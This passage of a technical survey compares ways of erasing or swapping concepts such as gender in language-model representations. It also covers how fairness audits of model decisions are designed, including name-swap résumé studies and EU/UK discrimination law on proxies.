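P is INLP's deletion, the sum runs over the classifiers, and α sets the strength of the change. If α = 1 and the directions have length 1, a vector on the wrong side of a classifier's boundary moves to its mirror image on the other side.

In the two-coordinate example, deleting b turns the vector of a female nurse, (1, 1), into (1, 0). Reflecting the original vector across the boundary b = 0 gives (1, −1), a male nurse. But AlterRep uses INLP's directions, including any slant in them. With the slanted probe a + 2b, the reflection is (−0.2, −1.4), so the edit changes the occupation as well as the gender.

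Other methods compute the change from the statistics of the two groups. The simplest adds the difference between the groups' mean vectors. Linear optimal transport uses a linear map that gives one group the mean and covariance of the other while moving the vectors as little as possible.

A third approach constructs counterfactuals by first erasing the concept. As Saillenfest recounts, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) assumed a structural causal model with Gaussian distributions and showed that an eraser's output can be an intermediate step towards the counterfactual representation. MUtE makes this connection exact by giving each group its own invertible map to a shared distribution. Applying the women's map to a woman's vector erases gender, and applying the inverse of the men's map to the result produces her counterfactual as a man. A vector and its counterfactual therefore always have the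 same erased version.

Infinitely many sets of maps meet this condition, and they pair women with men in different ways. Saillenfest chooses among them by assuming that changing the concept shifts every vector in roughly the same direction, as seems to happen with many concepts in language models. The algorithm repeatedly rotates all the vectors and then reshapes each coordinate's distribution within each group into a standard bell curve. The first reshaping lines up the groups' medians, so most of a vector's movement to its counterfactual follows the difference between the group averages.

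Here is how three of these approaches affect the representations of women in the two-coordinate example. The optimal eraser in this example is the product a × b, which gives female nurses and male surgeons the same value.

| Method | A female nurse becomes | A female surgeon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection across b = 0 | (1, −1), a male nurse | (−1, −1), a male surgeon |
| Matching means and covariances | (−0.2, −1) | (−2.2, −1) |
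| Optimal eraser's pairing | (−1, −1), a male surgeon | (1, −1), a male nurse |

Matching means and covariances produces vectors that belong to nobody, even though the edited women have the same average and spread as the men.

The correct row depends on the causal graph. Under the common-cause graph, a female nurse would still have been a nurse if she had been a man, so only the reflection is correct. Methods that match the groups cannot be correct under this graph, because they make the edited women resemble actual men. If we changed every woman's gender, 80% of them would still be nurses, but only 20% of actual men are nurses, so these methods have to change some of the women's occupations.

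Under the direct-influence graph, the group should resemble actual men, but this does not determine which individuals change. The optimal eraser's pairing turns every female nurse into a surgeon. That is correct if everybody's occupation responds to gender, but wrong for anyone who would have become a nurse regardless of gender. Swapping values avoids the puzzle about missing values but brings back the uncertainty about counterfactuals, which no dataset can remove.

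### Counterfactual vectors turned back into text

Saillenfest tested MUtE's counterfactuals by decoding them into text with a model that reconstructs a sentence from its vector. For 628 short biographies, words such as "he" and "her" in the decoded text matched the new gender 85% of the time, compared with 65% for linear optimal transport and 46% for adding the difference between averages. Decoding the vectors of biographies with correctly swapped words gave 98%, so the decoder accounts for little of the shortfall.

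Compared with the correctly swapped biographies, MUtE's texts scored 33 on BLEU, a standard measure of word-sequence overlap, while the simpler methods scored about 60. Saillenfest attributes the simpler methods' high scores to their changing too little. That is probably part of the explanation, but some of MUtE's changes are plainly unwanted. In one example, a man has a degree from a college in Pennsylvania and a doctorate from the University of South Carolina. MUtE's female version of the biography places the same college in South Carolina and the doctorate in Pennsylvania.

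The same vectors can make a classifier fairer without erasing anything. Saillenfest trained an occupation classifier on 50,000 biographies and their 50,000 counterfactuals, so the training data paired each person's occupation with both genders.

| Classifier trained on | Occupation accuracy | Gap in correct predictions | Gap in predicted occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 78.3% | 0.171 | 0.568 |
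| Originals and counterfactuals | about 76% | about 0.10 | about 0.47 |
| Erased vectors | 70.2% | 0.091 | 0.391 |

Adding counterfactuals lowers accuracy much less than erasure does, and it is almost as effective at narrowing the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognises their occupation. It leaves a larger gap in how often the classifier predicts each occupation for women and for men. The method suits someone who wants women and men in the same job to have equal chances of a correct prediction. The vectors still contain gender, however, so the method is not enough for someone who wants gender to be unrecoverable from them.

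### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues compared removing a concept from BERT's representations with replacing its value. The concept was the grammatical number of the sentence's subject ("boy"), and the edits were meant to preserve the number of a distracting noun before the verb ("keys"). They judged each edit with validation probes trained on unedited vectors from separate sentences. The two numbers were independent in those sentences, so information about one would not help a probe predict the other.

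Completeness measures how close the probe's prediction comes to the intended result. For a swap, it is the probability that the probe gives to the new value. For removal, the intended result is an undecided probe. If p is the probability the probe gives to "singular", then

completeness = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|,

which is 1 when the probe is undecided and 0 when it is certain. Selectivity is 1 when the probe's prediction for the distracting noun stays the same, and falls towards 0 as that prediction changes. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low. An edit that does nothing, for example, is perfectly selective but not at all complete.

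The table shows final-layer scores for each method at its most reliable setting. FGSM is the best of three methods that move a vector along the gradient of a nonlinear probe until the probe predicts the new value.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
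| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The comparison between AlterRep and INLP is the most informative, because they use the same classifiers and differ only in what they do with the directions. The gradient-based swaps were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The two removal methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues conclude that the fault probably lies in the idea of nullifying a concept rather than in any particular method.

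They raise a rival explanation themselves. The validation probes were trained on ordinary sentences, never on nullified vectors. Suppose INLP had removed all information about number, but the probe's boundary lay slightly to one side of the edited vectors, so the probe gave each one an 83% chance of being singular. Completeness would then be 0.34, almost exactly INLP's score.

The 50% target for removal is also questionable, because about 70% of the subjects in the data are singular. A well-calibrated probe should therefore give "singular" a probability of 70% for a sentence about "the sheep", so even a natural text that leaves number open would have a completeness of only 0.60. An eraser that reached this level with INLP's selectivity would have a reliability of 0.68, much better than 0.46 but still below AlterRep. A swap has an easier target, since it can push a vector well past the boundary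 without penalty, while removal has to stop exactly at the midpoint.

Despite these objections, INLP remains doubtful as a tool for explaining models. The parts of BERT that process the nullified vectors, like the probes, were not trained on such vectors. If a fixed probe classifies most of them as clearly singular or clearly plural, BERT may do so too, and its choice of verb would not show how it behaves without information about number. Canby and colleagues accept that protecting an attribute requires a different target, because an attacker can train a new probe on the edited vectors. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a method protects an attribute. They also did not test LEACE or mean projection, which caused much less collateral damage than INLP when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated amnesic probing.

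Canby and colleagues report that more reliable methods have a larger effect on BERT's verbs, but this result is weaker than it looks, because part of the difference between swapping and removal methods would appear even if both worked perfectly. A perfect swap should reverse every answer, whereas perfect removal should only make the model guess, which would still be right about half the time or more. AlterRep, a swapping method, made BERT prefer the wrong form almost every time, starting from 98.6% accuracy.

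### Swaps on newer models

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) used the same agreement sentences and scores on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Pythia (70 million).

| Final-layer score | Llama 3: AlterRep | Llama 3: HDMI | Pythia: AlterRep | Pythia: HDMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Selectivity | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
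| Reliability | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.89 |

AlterRep's completeness carried over to both models, but its selectivity did not hold up on Pythia, where the method was about as reliable as INLP was on BERT. Replacing a concept's value therefore does not guarantee reliability. The study did not test any removal methods, so the comparison between removal and replacement relies on the BERT results.

The new method, HDMI, edits the hidden vector without a probe. It moves the vector in the direction that raises the model's score for the target verb ("are") and lowers its score for the original one ("is"). When Khorasani and colleagues raised only the target's score, reliability on Llama 3 fell from 0.87 to 0.78.

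Because HDMI directly targets the output, a changed verb is not evidence that the model normally chooses verbs by number. The validation probe is more informative because it also classifies the vectors that lead to "are" as plural. Khorasani and colleagues add that such edits are interventions rather than strict counterfactuals, which would require rerunning the same process under the same background conditions.

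Swapping a value at one position can also make it inconsistent with the rest of the text. In a variant of HDMI for editing text, the user changed "his" to "her" in a sentence about a boy who took his own bag. The model continued with "She was very upset", but the subject of the edited sentence was still "the boy".

### Comparison with known effects

Probes test an edit by trying to predict the concept from the edited vector. A benchmark such as CEBaB instead measures how well the edit predicts the model's behaviour. In CEBaB, the actual effect of changing a concept is the model's output for a review rewritten with that change minus its output for the original review. An explanation method has to estimate this difference without seeing the rewritten review.

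Abraham and colleagues tested several methods, including INLP, and found that most could not beat a simple baseline that finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and uses the model's output for that review. Erasure estimates an effect by comparing the model's output before and after deleting the concept, without using the concept's new value. It therefore predicts the same effect for making the food bad as for leaving it out, although in the lobster review the first changes the rating by two stars and the second by one.

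CEBaB's crowdworkers changed one aspect and kept everything else the same. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) instead let a change to one concept alter the concepts that depend on it. They defined causal models for three tasks: detecting a disease from a patient's description, screening job applicants, and predicting whether a nurse will experience violence at work. GPT-4o wrote a text for each set of concept values. To make a counterfactual, they changed one concept, recomputed its effects with the same random noise, and had GPT-4o write the new text from the same outline and persona. In one example, changing a nurse's gender from male to female also moves her from the psychiatric department to intensive care, because gender influences department in that causal model.

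Toker and colleagues applied LEACE only to the disease data. They explain that erasing a symptom has a clear meaning because a symptom can be absent, whereas changing gender or occupation always replaces one value with another. Their results for the disease task are below. Error is a distance from the true effects (0 is perfect), and order-faithfulness is how often a method correctly orders the effects of two changes (1 is perfect).

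| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Similar real texts, compared with a model fine-tuned for the task | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Similar real texts, compared by their predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Counterfactual texts written by another language model | 0.67 | 0.36 |

LEACE ordered effects about as well as random guessing would. Its scores average over three models and the others over five, so small differences mean little, but the gap between LEACE and the first two methods is large.

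This is evidence against LEACE as an explanation method, even for a concept that can be absent, but the test may not suit what LEACE does. LEACE gives patients with and without headaches the same average vector, which is the average for all patients, rather than moving headache patients to the state of having no headache. If 30% of patients have headaches and a linear predictor can identify them perfectly, LEACE moves the vectors of headache patients 70% of the way towards the others and moves everyone else's 30% of the way towards the headache patients. An eraser that moved only the vectors of patients with headaches would match Toker and colleagues' definition better.

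Their reason for leaving out gender also depends on how they built the benchmark. Gender in their causal models is either female or male, with no value for a text that does not mention it, so there is no true effect of removal to compare with. A benchmark can include such a value, as CEBaB does with its "unknown" label.

The bottom row of the table is evidence against simply preferring replacement. The other language model replaced the value, but its texts predicted the effects no better than LEACE did. Earlier research had found that such texts were the best explanations on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate how people edit a review, which helps when people wrote the reference texts but not when a causal model determines what else has to change. That is plausible, but telling a model which other concepts may change does not seem to be enough. On the job-screening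 data, an instruction to keep all other concepts fixed gave a slightly smaller error (0.54) than one that listed the concepts the change could affect (0.57).

The best methods on LIBERTy use existing texts that already have the concept's new value, so every vector they feed to the model comes from an existing text. LIBERTy's texts are synthetic, which limits how far the results generalize, although 13 human annotators rated the counterfactuals' plausibility at 4.4 out of 5 on average.

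### When a model fills in the missing value

A removal test is also valid only if the model works without the missing value, but the model may fill in an estimate instead. Given text about a nurse of unstated gender, for example, a model might treat the nurse as probably a woman. In the two-coordinate example, the average of b among nurses is 0.6, so suppose the model uses 0.6 when a nurse's b is missing. (TC-LEACE writes this value into the vector.) Removing gender then changes b by 0.4 for a female nurse (from 1 to 0.6) and by 1.6 for a male nurse (from −1 to 0.6), while swapping gender changes b by 2 for both.

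The stronger the association, the less removal affects people who fit the stereotype. If 95% of nurses were women, the model would fill in 0.9, and removal would change a female nurse's b by only 0.1. A model that relies heavily on gender would then seem to barely use it for these people. The same can happen after editing a single vector inside a network, if later layers can recover the concept from the vectors of other words.

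*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness et al., 2025) uses both kinds of edit to check whether language models' explanations of their answers are faithful. A second language model rewrites each question to either replace a concept's value or make that value impossible to determine, while keeping everything else the same. This procedure assumes that each concept can change without affecting the others.

Removing a concept can conflict with leaving other concepts unchanged. Suppose a question states a person's race and gives a name that is common in one racial group. If the edit deletes the race but keeps the name, a model may infer the race from the name, and its answer may hardly change even if race affects its answers. If the edit also deletes the name, it removes a second concept, and the experimenter cannot tell which removal changed the answer. Stating a different race keeps the name but overrides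 the inference, at least if the model gives more weight to an explicit statement than to a name.

When a concept is explicit, swapping its value can reveal a large effect. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a short list of good qualities. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender. If no gender had been stated, it would probably have chosen the older candidate between 26% and 70% of the time, so for at least one of the two versions, removing gender would have shown a smaller effect than swapping it.

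### Keeping edits close to natural representations

Like the mixed vectors of Guerner and colleagues, the vectors produced by both kinds of edit can be unlike any that a text produces. Avitan and colleagues propose that natural representations lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. They argue that an edit that moves a representation off this surface damages other concepts more than an equally effective edit that keeps it on the surface.

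MANCE trains a nonlinear probe for the concept and finds the direction to move each vector to change the probe's prediction. It then finds the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited representations and computes the main directions in which these neighbours differ. It applies only the part of the edit that lies along those directions, and limits each step to a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbours. It repeats this process, training a new probe every eight rounds to find information that the last one missed.

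Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE on representations from 13 language models, with gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as the concepts. To measure leakage, they trained a new nonlinear probe to predict the concept and calculated how much its accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common value. To compare methods fairly, they let each one lower accuracy on a second concept, such as profession, by at most one percentage point.

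| Eraser | Leakage alone | Leakage with MANCE added |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 19.1 points | 1.5 points |
| INLP | 15.2 points | 1.8 points |
| IGBP, a nonlinear eraser | 11.5 points | 1.6 points |

The comparison with linear erasers somewhat favors MANCE, since LEACE and INLP were not designed to stop a nonlinear probe. A better test is to compare MANCE with a version that lacks the surface constraint. That version left 6 to 10 points of leakage, depending on how much damage was allowed, while the full method left 0 to 1.6. But the version without the constraint also used one step size for every vector, whereas MANCE sets a separate limit for each, so some of the improvement may come from those limits and not from following the surface.

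Gender was the hardest of the three concepts to remove, because it correlates with profession. The strongest version of MANCE reduced the probe's accuracy to chance on 3 of the 13 models with one point of damage allowed, and on 12 with five points allowed. Obliviator did not reduce it to chance on any model at either level.

These results support keeping edits near natural representations, but they don't show that the final vectors are natural, because the strongest version starts with LEACE and another closed-form edit, neither of which follows the surface, before taking constrained steps. The constraint works best when the concept varies among a vector's neighbours. In the two-coordinate example, every person has b = 1 or b = −1. If a female nurse's nearest neighbours were all women, they would all have the same b, and MANCE would have no permitted direction in which to remove it. This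 is less of a problem with real biographies, because some barely reveal the person's gender, and their vectors may lie between the two groups.

Avitan and colleagues judge success by training new probes on the edited vectors, which is the appropriate test for withholding a concept. To explain the model, one instead needs to know whether the unmodified model would treat those vectors as it treats a text that does not specify the concept's value.

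## Which definition an audit should adopt

An audit has to end in a claim that other people can rely on, such as "this system does not discriminate by gender". Each definition of erasure supports a different claim, and even full independence, which seems strict enough to support them all, does not. For example, the product a × b is independent of gender, but it can still depend causally on gender and reveal it to anyone who knows a person's occupation. Auditors therefore have to decide what they want to certify before they choose a test.

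### Matching the definition to the claim

Most audits aim at one of four claims.

| Claim | Definition that fits | Evidence needed | Possible false assurance | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipient cannot infer the attribute | No recoverable information, or none beyond what the recipient knows | New attackers, including nonlinear ones, with the recipient's other data | A linear probe at chance | Counting what the recipient already knew |
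| Decisions do not depend on the attribute | Counterfactual invariance | Matched inputs and repeated runs | Equal selection rates | Inputs that reveal the attribute |
| A rule uses no unlawful proxy | No objectionable causal path | The proxy's link to the attribute, its influence on decisions, and any legal justification | A proxy that carries few bits about the attribute | Any correlated feature |
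| A model does not use the concept | No concept-causal features | Internal edits, checked on a classifier known to ignore the concept | A model that fills in the missing value | An edit that also damages a correlate |

For the first claim, suppose a hospital group publishes coordinate a for each employee. A recipient with no other data can guess gender from it, so it would be wrong to approve the release under the causal or the conditional definition. But if the recipient already has a staff list with everyone's occupation, coordinate a adds no new information about gender, and a test for full independence would wrongly fail the release. The auditor therefore has to establish what the recipient knows and give the attacker the same information.

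Two hiring rules illustrate the second claim. An employer choosing among the people in the example might hire the nurses, or anyone whose job is typical of their gender.

| | Hire nurses | Hire people in gender-typical jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 80% | 80% |
| Men hired | 20% | 80% |
| Decisions that change if only the stated gender changes | 0% | 100% |

Comparing hiring rates flags only the first rule, while swapping the stated gender flags only the second. The second rule rejects a female surgeon and hires a male one, so its equal hiring rates would mislead anyone who wants decisions not to depend on gender. Flagging the first rule is a mistake only under the common-cause graph. Under the direct-influence graph, gender affects hiring through occupation, and swapping gender without changing occupation does not detect that effect.

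The claim that a model does not use a concept is stronger than the claim that its decisions do not depend on the concept. A screening model might use gender to choose the pronouns in its written summary of a candidate and still score women and men alike. This model should pass an audit of its decisions but fail an audit of its internal computation. A fall in accuracy after erasure is weak evidence that a model uses the concept, since INLP also lowered the accuracy of Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers, which did not use it. If accuracy does not fall, that is also weak evidence that the model does not use the concept if it can infer the missing value from other words.

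### Résumés that reveal more than models use

Employers who remove names from applications often hope to ensure that reviewers can't tell an applicant's background and that decisions don't depend on it. Recent experiments with language models suggest that such information can remain easy to detect even when it has no visible effect on decisions.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. The versions differed only in a passage about community involvement, activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or none. Every version listed English as the only language, because earlier work had attributed most of the leakage from anonymised résumés to declared languages.

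Nine open-weight models identified the intended background about 76% of the time overall. They were always right when the cues were most explicit, but accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across models when the cues were faintest. An employer who redacts names, nationalities and languages therefore cannot certify that a model is unable to infer ethnicity, because evidence of it remains throughout ordinary sentences.

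When Chen and Xiao had models score the same résumés against job descriptions, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. The shortlisting decisions add little evidence, because most models shortlisted every candidate, so their decisions could not differ by group.

Chen and Xiao also show that a test's format can produce an apparent bias. In another experiment, models had to pick a winner from each pair of résumés. The results implied a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 relative to Anglo candidates, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. But the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first, and they preferred the passage with no ethnic cues to all the others, including the Anglo one. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs. Allowing ties can hide a slight preference,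 so the models may still have had one, but this result removes the evidence for a large one.

Information about gender can remain in even less obvious places. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write a German résumé from each of 30 anonymous job-matching profiles. They repeated this with 40 names, half male and half female, half German and half Turkish. They then deleted the names, replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, and trained a simple classifier on word frequencies.

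| Model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

Chance is 50%. The most consistent clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often when the name was female. For male names, GPT-4o-mini tended to write *Fachmann*, and Gemini the informal *Profi*. Neutralisation merged *Fachmann* and its feminine counterpart *Fachfrau* into a single term, but that term still differed from *Fachkraft*.

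The definitions disagree less than usual about this leak. The experimenters changed only the name within each profile, so the name caused the differences in wording, which reveal gender even to someone who knows the applicant's qualifications. An employer seems to have no need to permit this leak. However, a screening model might not act on these differences, and Leininger and colleagues warn that recoverable gender is not direct evidence of discriminatory hiring.

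Tests of what a model associates with a name can raise the same false alarm. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models on 30 Chilean surnames, of which ten were associated with the elite, ten were common and ten were rare. In one test, each model was given only a surname and divided 100 points among levels of university prestige or types of secondary school. In another, it scored synthetic applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, using records that differed only in the name. The table compares elite with common surnames for four of the models.

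| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Extra decision score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |

Across all eight models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.20 (p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the first two rows show that a strong association need not affect decisions. For five of the models, the results rule out an effect larger than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction.

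The study also illustrates the difference between removing a cue and changing it. Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants 2.7 points lower with an elite surname than with no name, and 3.3 points lower with a common surname than with no name. An auditor who compared only elite surnames with no name might report a bias against the elite, but the model seems to give lower scores to applications with any name.

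None of this shows that models ignore such cues in real use. The applicants were synthetic, and the records contained clear evidence for the models to judge. Karvonen and Marks found gaps using prompts with realistic details about a company, so a test that finds no gap with sparse prompts may not rule one out in deployment.

### What a name swap changes

Economists have long tested employers by sending them matching applications under different names, and many audits of language models copy this design. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) applied it to hiring, lending and medical triage. They wrote profiles with no demographic content and submitted each under six names that suggested a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Four models made 7,909 decisions under several kinds of prompt, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

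Language models often give different scores to identical prompts, so an auditor has to know how much variation to expect when nothing has changed. Morla and colleagues found that they had first estimated this incorrectly, by comparing the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores with the gap between two runs of the same prompt. Six scores are more likely than two to include an extreme one, so even if the model ignores names, the first gap is larger on average, by a factor of 2.25 for normally distributed noise. Their early draft had reported a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity, but nearly all of it came from comparing six scores with two.

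They then used two better tests. The first compares the spread across six names with the spread that six repeated runs would produce. The second shuffles the group labels within each profile to check whether the same groups tend to score high or low across profiles. Of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, four failed the second test after correction for multiple comparisons, all in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Karvonen and Marks found a bias in the same direction, but the effect here is small and three of the four models come from one company. Two other combinations had an unusually wide spread but no consistent order among the groups.

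The meaning of the names is less clear than the scores. Ten volunteers rated each name on its own and always identified the intended race. But they also judged the Black names lower-status in 56% of ratings and the White names in none, and they took the Hispanic names to belong to foreign-born people in 95% of ratings. A difference in scores between names could therefore reflect race, class or perceived nationality. Morla and colleagues say they measure a response to everything a name suggests, and they don't interpret the Hispanic results as effects of race.

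One way to check for this is to state the attribute explicitly too. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used both approaches in medical cases covering four races and two sexes. In their larger study, which tested 24 configurations of 17 models, none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction. Ratings of pain severity were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker, and their smaller study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. Responses varied far more between configurations than between patients. For the same reference patient, the share of responses giving the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. Certifying one configuration may therefore provide little evidence about another.

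Agreement between two kinds of cue is reassuring but not guaranteed. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts by Tonneau and colleagues, in which different cues for the same group changed a model's responses in only partly overlapping ways. An audit that uses only one kind of cue can therefore miss a problem that another kind would have revealed.

A name swap also leaves the rest of the application unchanged, including features correlated with the attribute. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared demographic swaps with swaps of prestige, such as replacing MIT with a state university or a leading bank's analyst with an amateur blogger. It tested 11 models on about 300 short cases each, in ten fields. On average, decisions changed for 2.2% of demographic swaps and 5.8% of prestige swaps. Trivial edits, such as new punctuation or a synonym, changed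 about 5%, so the overall average for prestige is barely above noise. In finance, however, prestige swaps changed 22.6% of decisions.

Basu and Chakraborty classify prestige as irrelevant to the decision. That is reasonable for an investment with identical accounts, but an employer might argue that a university's name is evidence about a candidate's training. If the employer is right, the 10.9% of hiring decisions that changed with prestige are not clearly errors. They could still disadvantage a group with less access to prestigious universities, and a name swap would not detect this. As with occupation in the two-coordinate example, the auditor has to decide whether to permit prestige to influence the decision.

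### Whether race and sex can change on their own

Auditors swap names partly because they can't swap the attribute itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the obstacle is conceptual as well as practical. Causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that someone could alter without changing the others. In a graph of the Berkeley admissions, the arrow from sex to department therefore implies that sex is separate from the pattern of who applies to study mathematics. Sex would have to keep its meaning and its other effects even if that pattern disappeared.

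Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. The Pope's infallibility and Sunday Mass are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, not effects of some separate Catholic property. If all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass and attended Saturday services at a temple, a modular graph would still treat the category "Catholic" as unchanged. They call such relations constitutive, and argue that the idea of mathematics as a male subject is similarly part of what sex means in our society, so "the effect of sex with the department held fixed" has no clear meaning.

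If they are right, the two-coordinate example starts from a mistake, because the expectation that nurses are women would be part of what gender is. Deleting b would then remove a label but leave part of gender in the representation. Finding the correct causal graph would not help, because both graphs treat gender and occupation as separate variables.

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, answered earlier critics of modularity by saying that we can reason about an intervention without being able to carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that feasibility isn't the problem. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, and studying the ion doesn't tell us how water behaves with one atom fewer.

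Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what race is. They consider the statement that Nora would have received a loan if she had not been Latina. On a sceptical view, races don't exist, so there is nothing to change. On a constructivist view, race is a product of history and power, and it is unclear how one person's race could change while the rest of her life stayed the same. The procedure fits easily only with the view that race is a biological trait, which they consider scientifically outdated. They add that someone has to choose which of Nora's other features stay fixed, and that this choice can determine whether the statement is true.

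Kusner and colleagues had already offered a reply: an experimenter can intervene on a particular aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this because people do not share one perception of race. Their objection is strong against a general claim about the effects of race in society, but weaker against an audit of a single model, which needs to establish only how that model responds.

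Morla and colleagues go further and treat the cue itself as the thing they change. They describe their experiment as a substitution of names and explicitly do not claim to intervene on race. This substitution satisfies modularity, because anyone can change the name on a résumé without changing any other word. Changing only the names supports a narrower conclusion. An auditor can check whether these names changed the model's decisions, but concluding that race does not affect those decisions also requires an account of what race is and whether the names convey it.

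Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument still matters when the auditor interprets a difference. Morla and colleagues treat the lower perceived status of Black names as a confounder. If low status is part of what being Black means to people in the United States, an experiment that matched the names for status would remove part of what it was meant to study. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an experimenter can alter a single case, for example by telling an employer that a Catholic candidate rejects papal infallibility. But they doubt that the result isolates the effect of one feature, and they extend this criticism to the usual interpretation of name-swap studies.

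The objection also applies in part to statistical definitions. They don't require imagining a change of race, but someone still has to sort people into groups. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see the same error in adjusting for features that correlate with a category, as the conditional definition does when it compares women and men within an occupation. The claim that a recipient cannot infer a recorded label is least affected, because it doesn't depend on what the label means.

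Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want a diagram of what constitutes a social category, so that people can argue about which practices wrongly act on it. Kasirzadeh and Smart list questions for designers to answer openly, such as which account of race they have adopted and what they lose by turning it into a variable. Neither pair of critics proposes to stop measuring discrimination. An auditor could easily publish answers to those questions beside the results, but would still need a test of how the model behaves.

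### How discrimination law treats proxies

Despite these objections, EU and UK courts routinely ask how an employer would have treated a hypothetical person without the protected attribute. They distinguish direct discrimination, which is worse treatment because of the attribute, from indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage. A decision-maker can defend indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, but can rarely defend direct discrimination. Whether the use of a proxy can be defended therefore depends largely on which category it falls into.

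Weerts and colleagues (2024) explain that, under the case law, a criterion can be directly discriminatory if it is "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute, even if nobody intended to discriminate. All the cases below except *James* come from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

| Criterion | Attribute | Direct discrimination? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Sex | Yes | *Dekker* (1990) |
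| Marriage, where same-sex couples cannot marry | Sexual orientation | Yes | *Maruko* (2008) |
| Having reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men | Sex | Yes | *James v Eastleigh* (UK, 1990) |
| Wearing large, conspicuous signs of belief | Religion | Liable to be | *WABE* (2021) |
| Wearing any visible sign of belief | Religion | No | *WABE* (2021) |
| Country of birth | Ethnic origin | No | *Jyske Finans* (2017) |

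UK courts require an exact correspondence, so everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the attribute. In *James*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people over retirement age, and the difference between men's and women's retirement ages disadvantaged only men between 60 and 64. It did not matter that other men were unaffected. The EU court's approach is somewhat broader, since a person may wear a large sign for political rather than religious reasons.

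Weerts and colleagues infer that direct discrimination requires a deterministic link, meaning that the criterion would not have applied to the person but for their protected attribute. No court has stated this as a rule. If it is correct, the number of bits a feature carries about a protected attribute is a poor guide to the feature's legal status. Suppose half of a firm's applicants are women and 5% of the women are pregnant. Pregnancy carries only about 0.025 bits about sex, and a probe given only that feature would predict sex correctly 52.5% of the time. Occupation in the two-coordinate example carries eleven times as much information. But a rule against pregnant applicants is direct sex discrimination, whereas a rule against surgeons probably isn't, because it also excludes women who are surgeons.

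Weerts and colleagues found similar mismatches in 48,842 US census records. They measured dependence on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (interchangeable), and a person's relationship to the householder scored only 0.271 with sex. Yet all but four of the 22,047 people recorded as a husband or wife had the expected sex, and Weerts and colleagues consider these two categories almost certainly linked to sex in law. All 23 people from Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but a court would be less likely to accept Laos as a proxy for race, because the sample is tiny and the court in *Jyske Finans* refused to presume that each country has a single ethnic origin.

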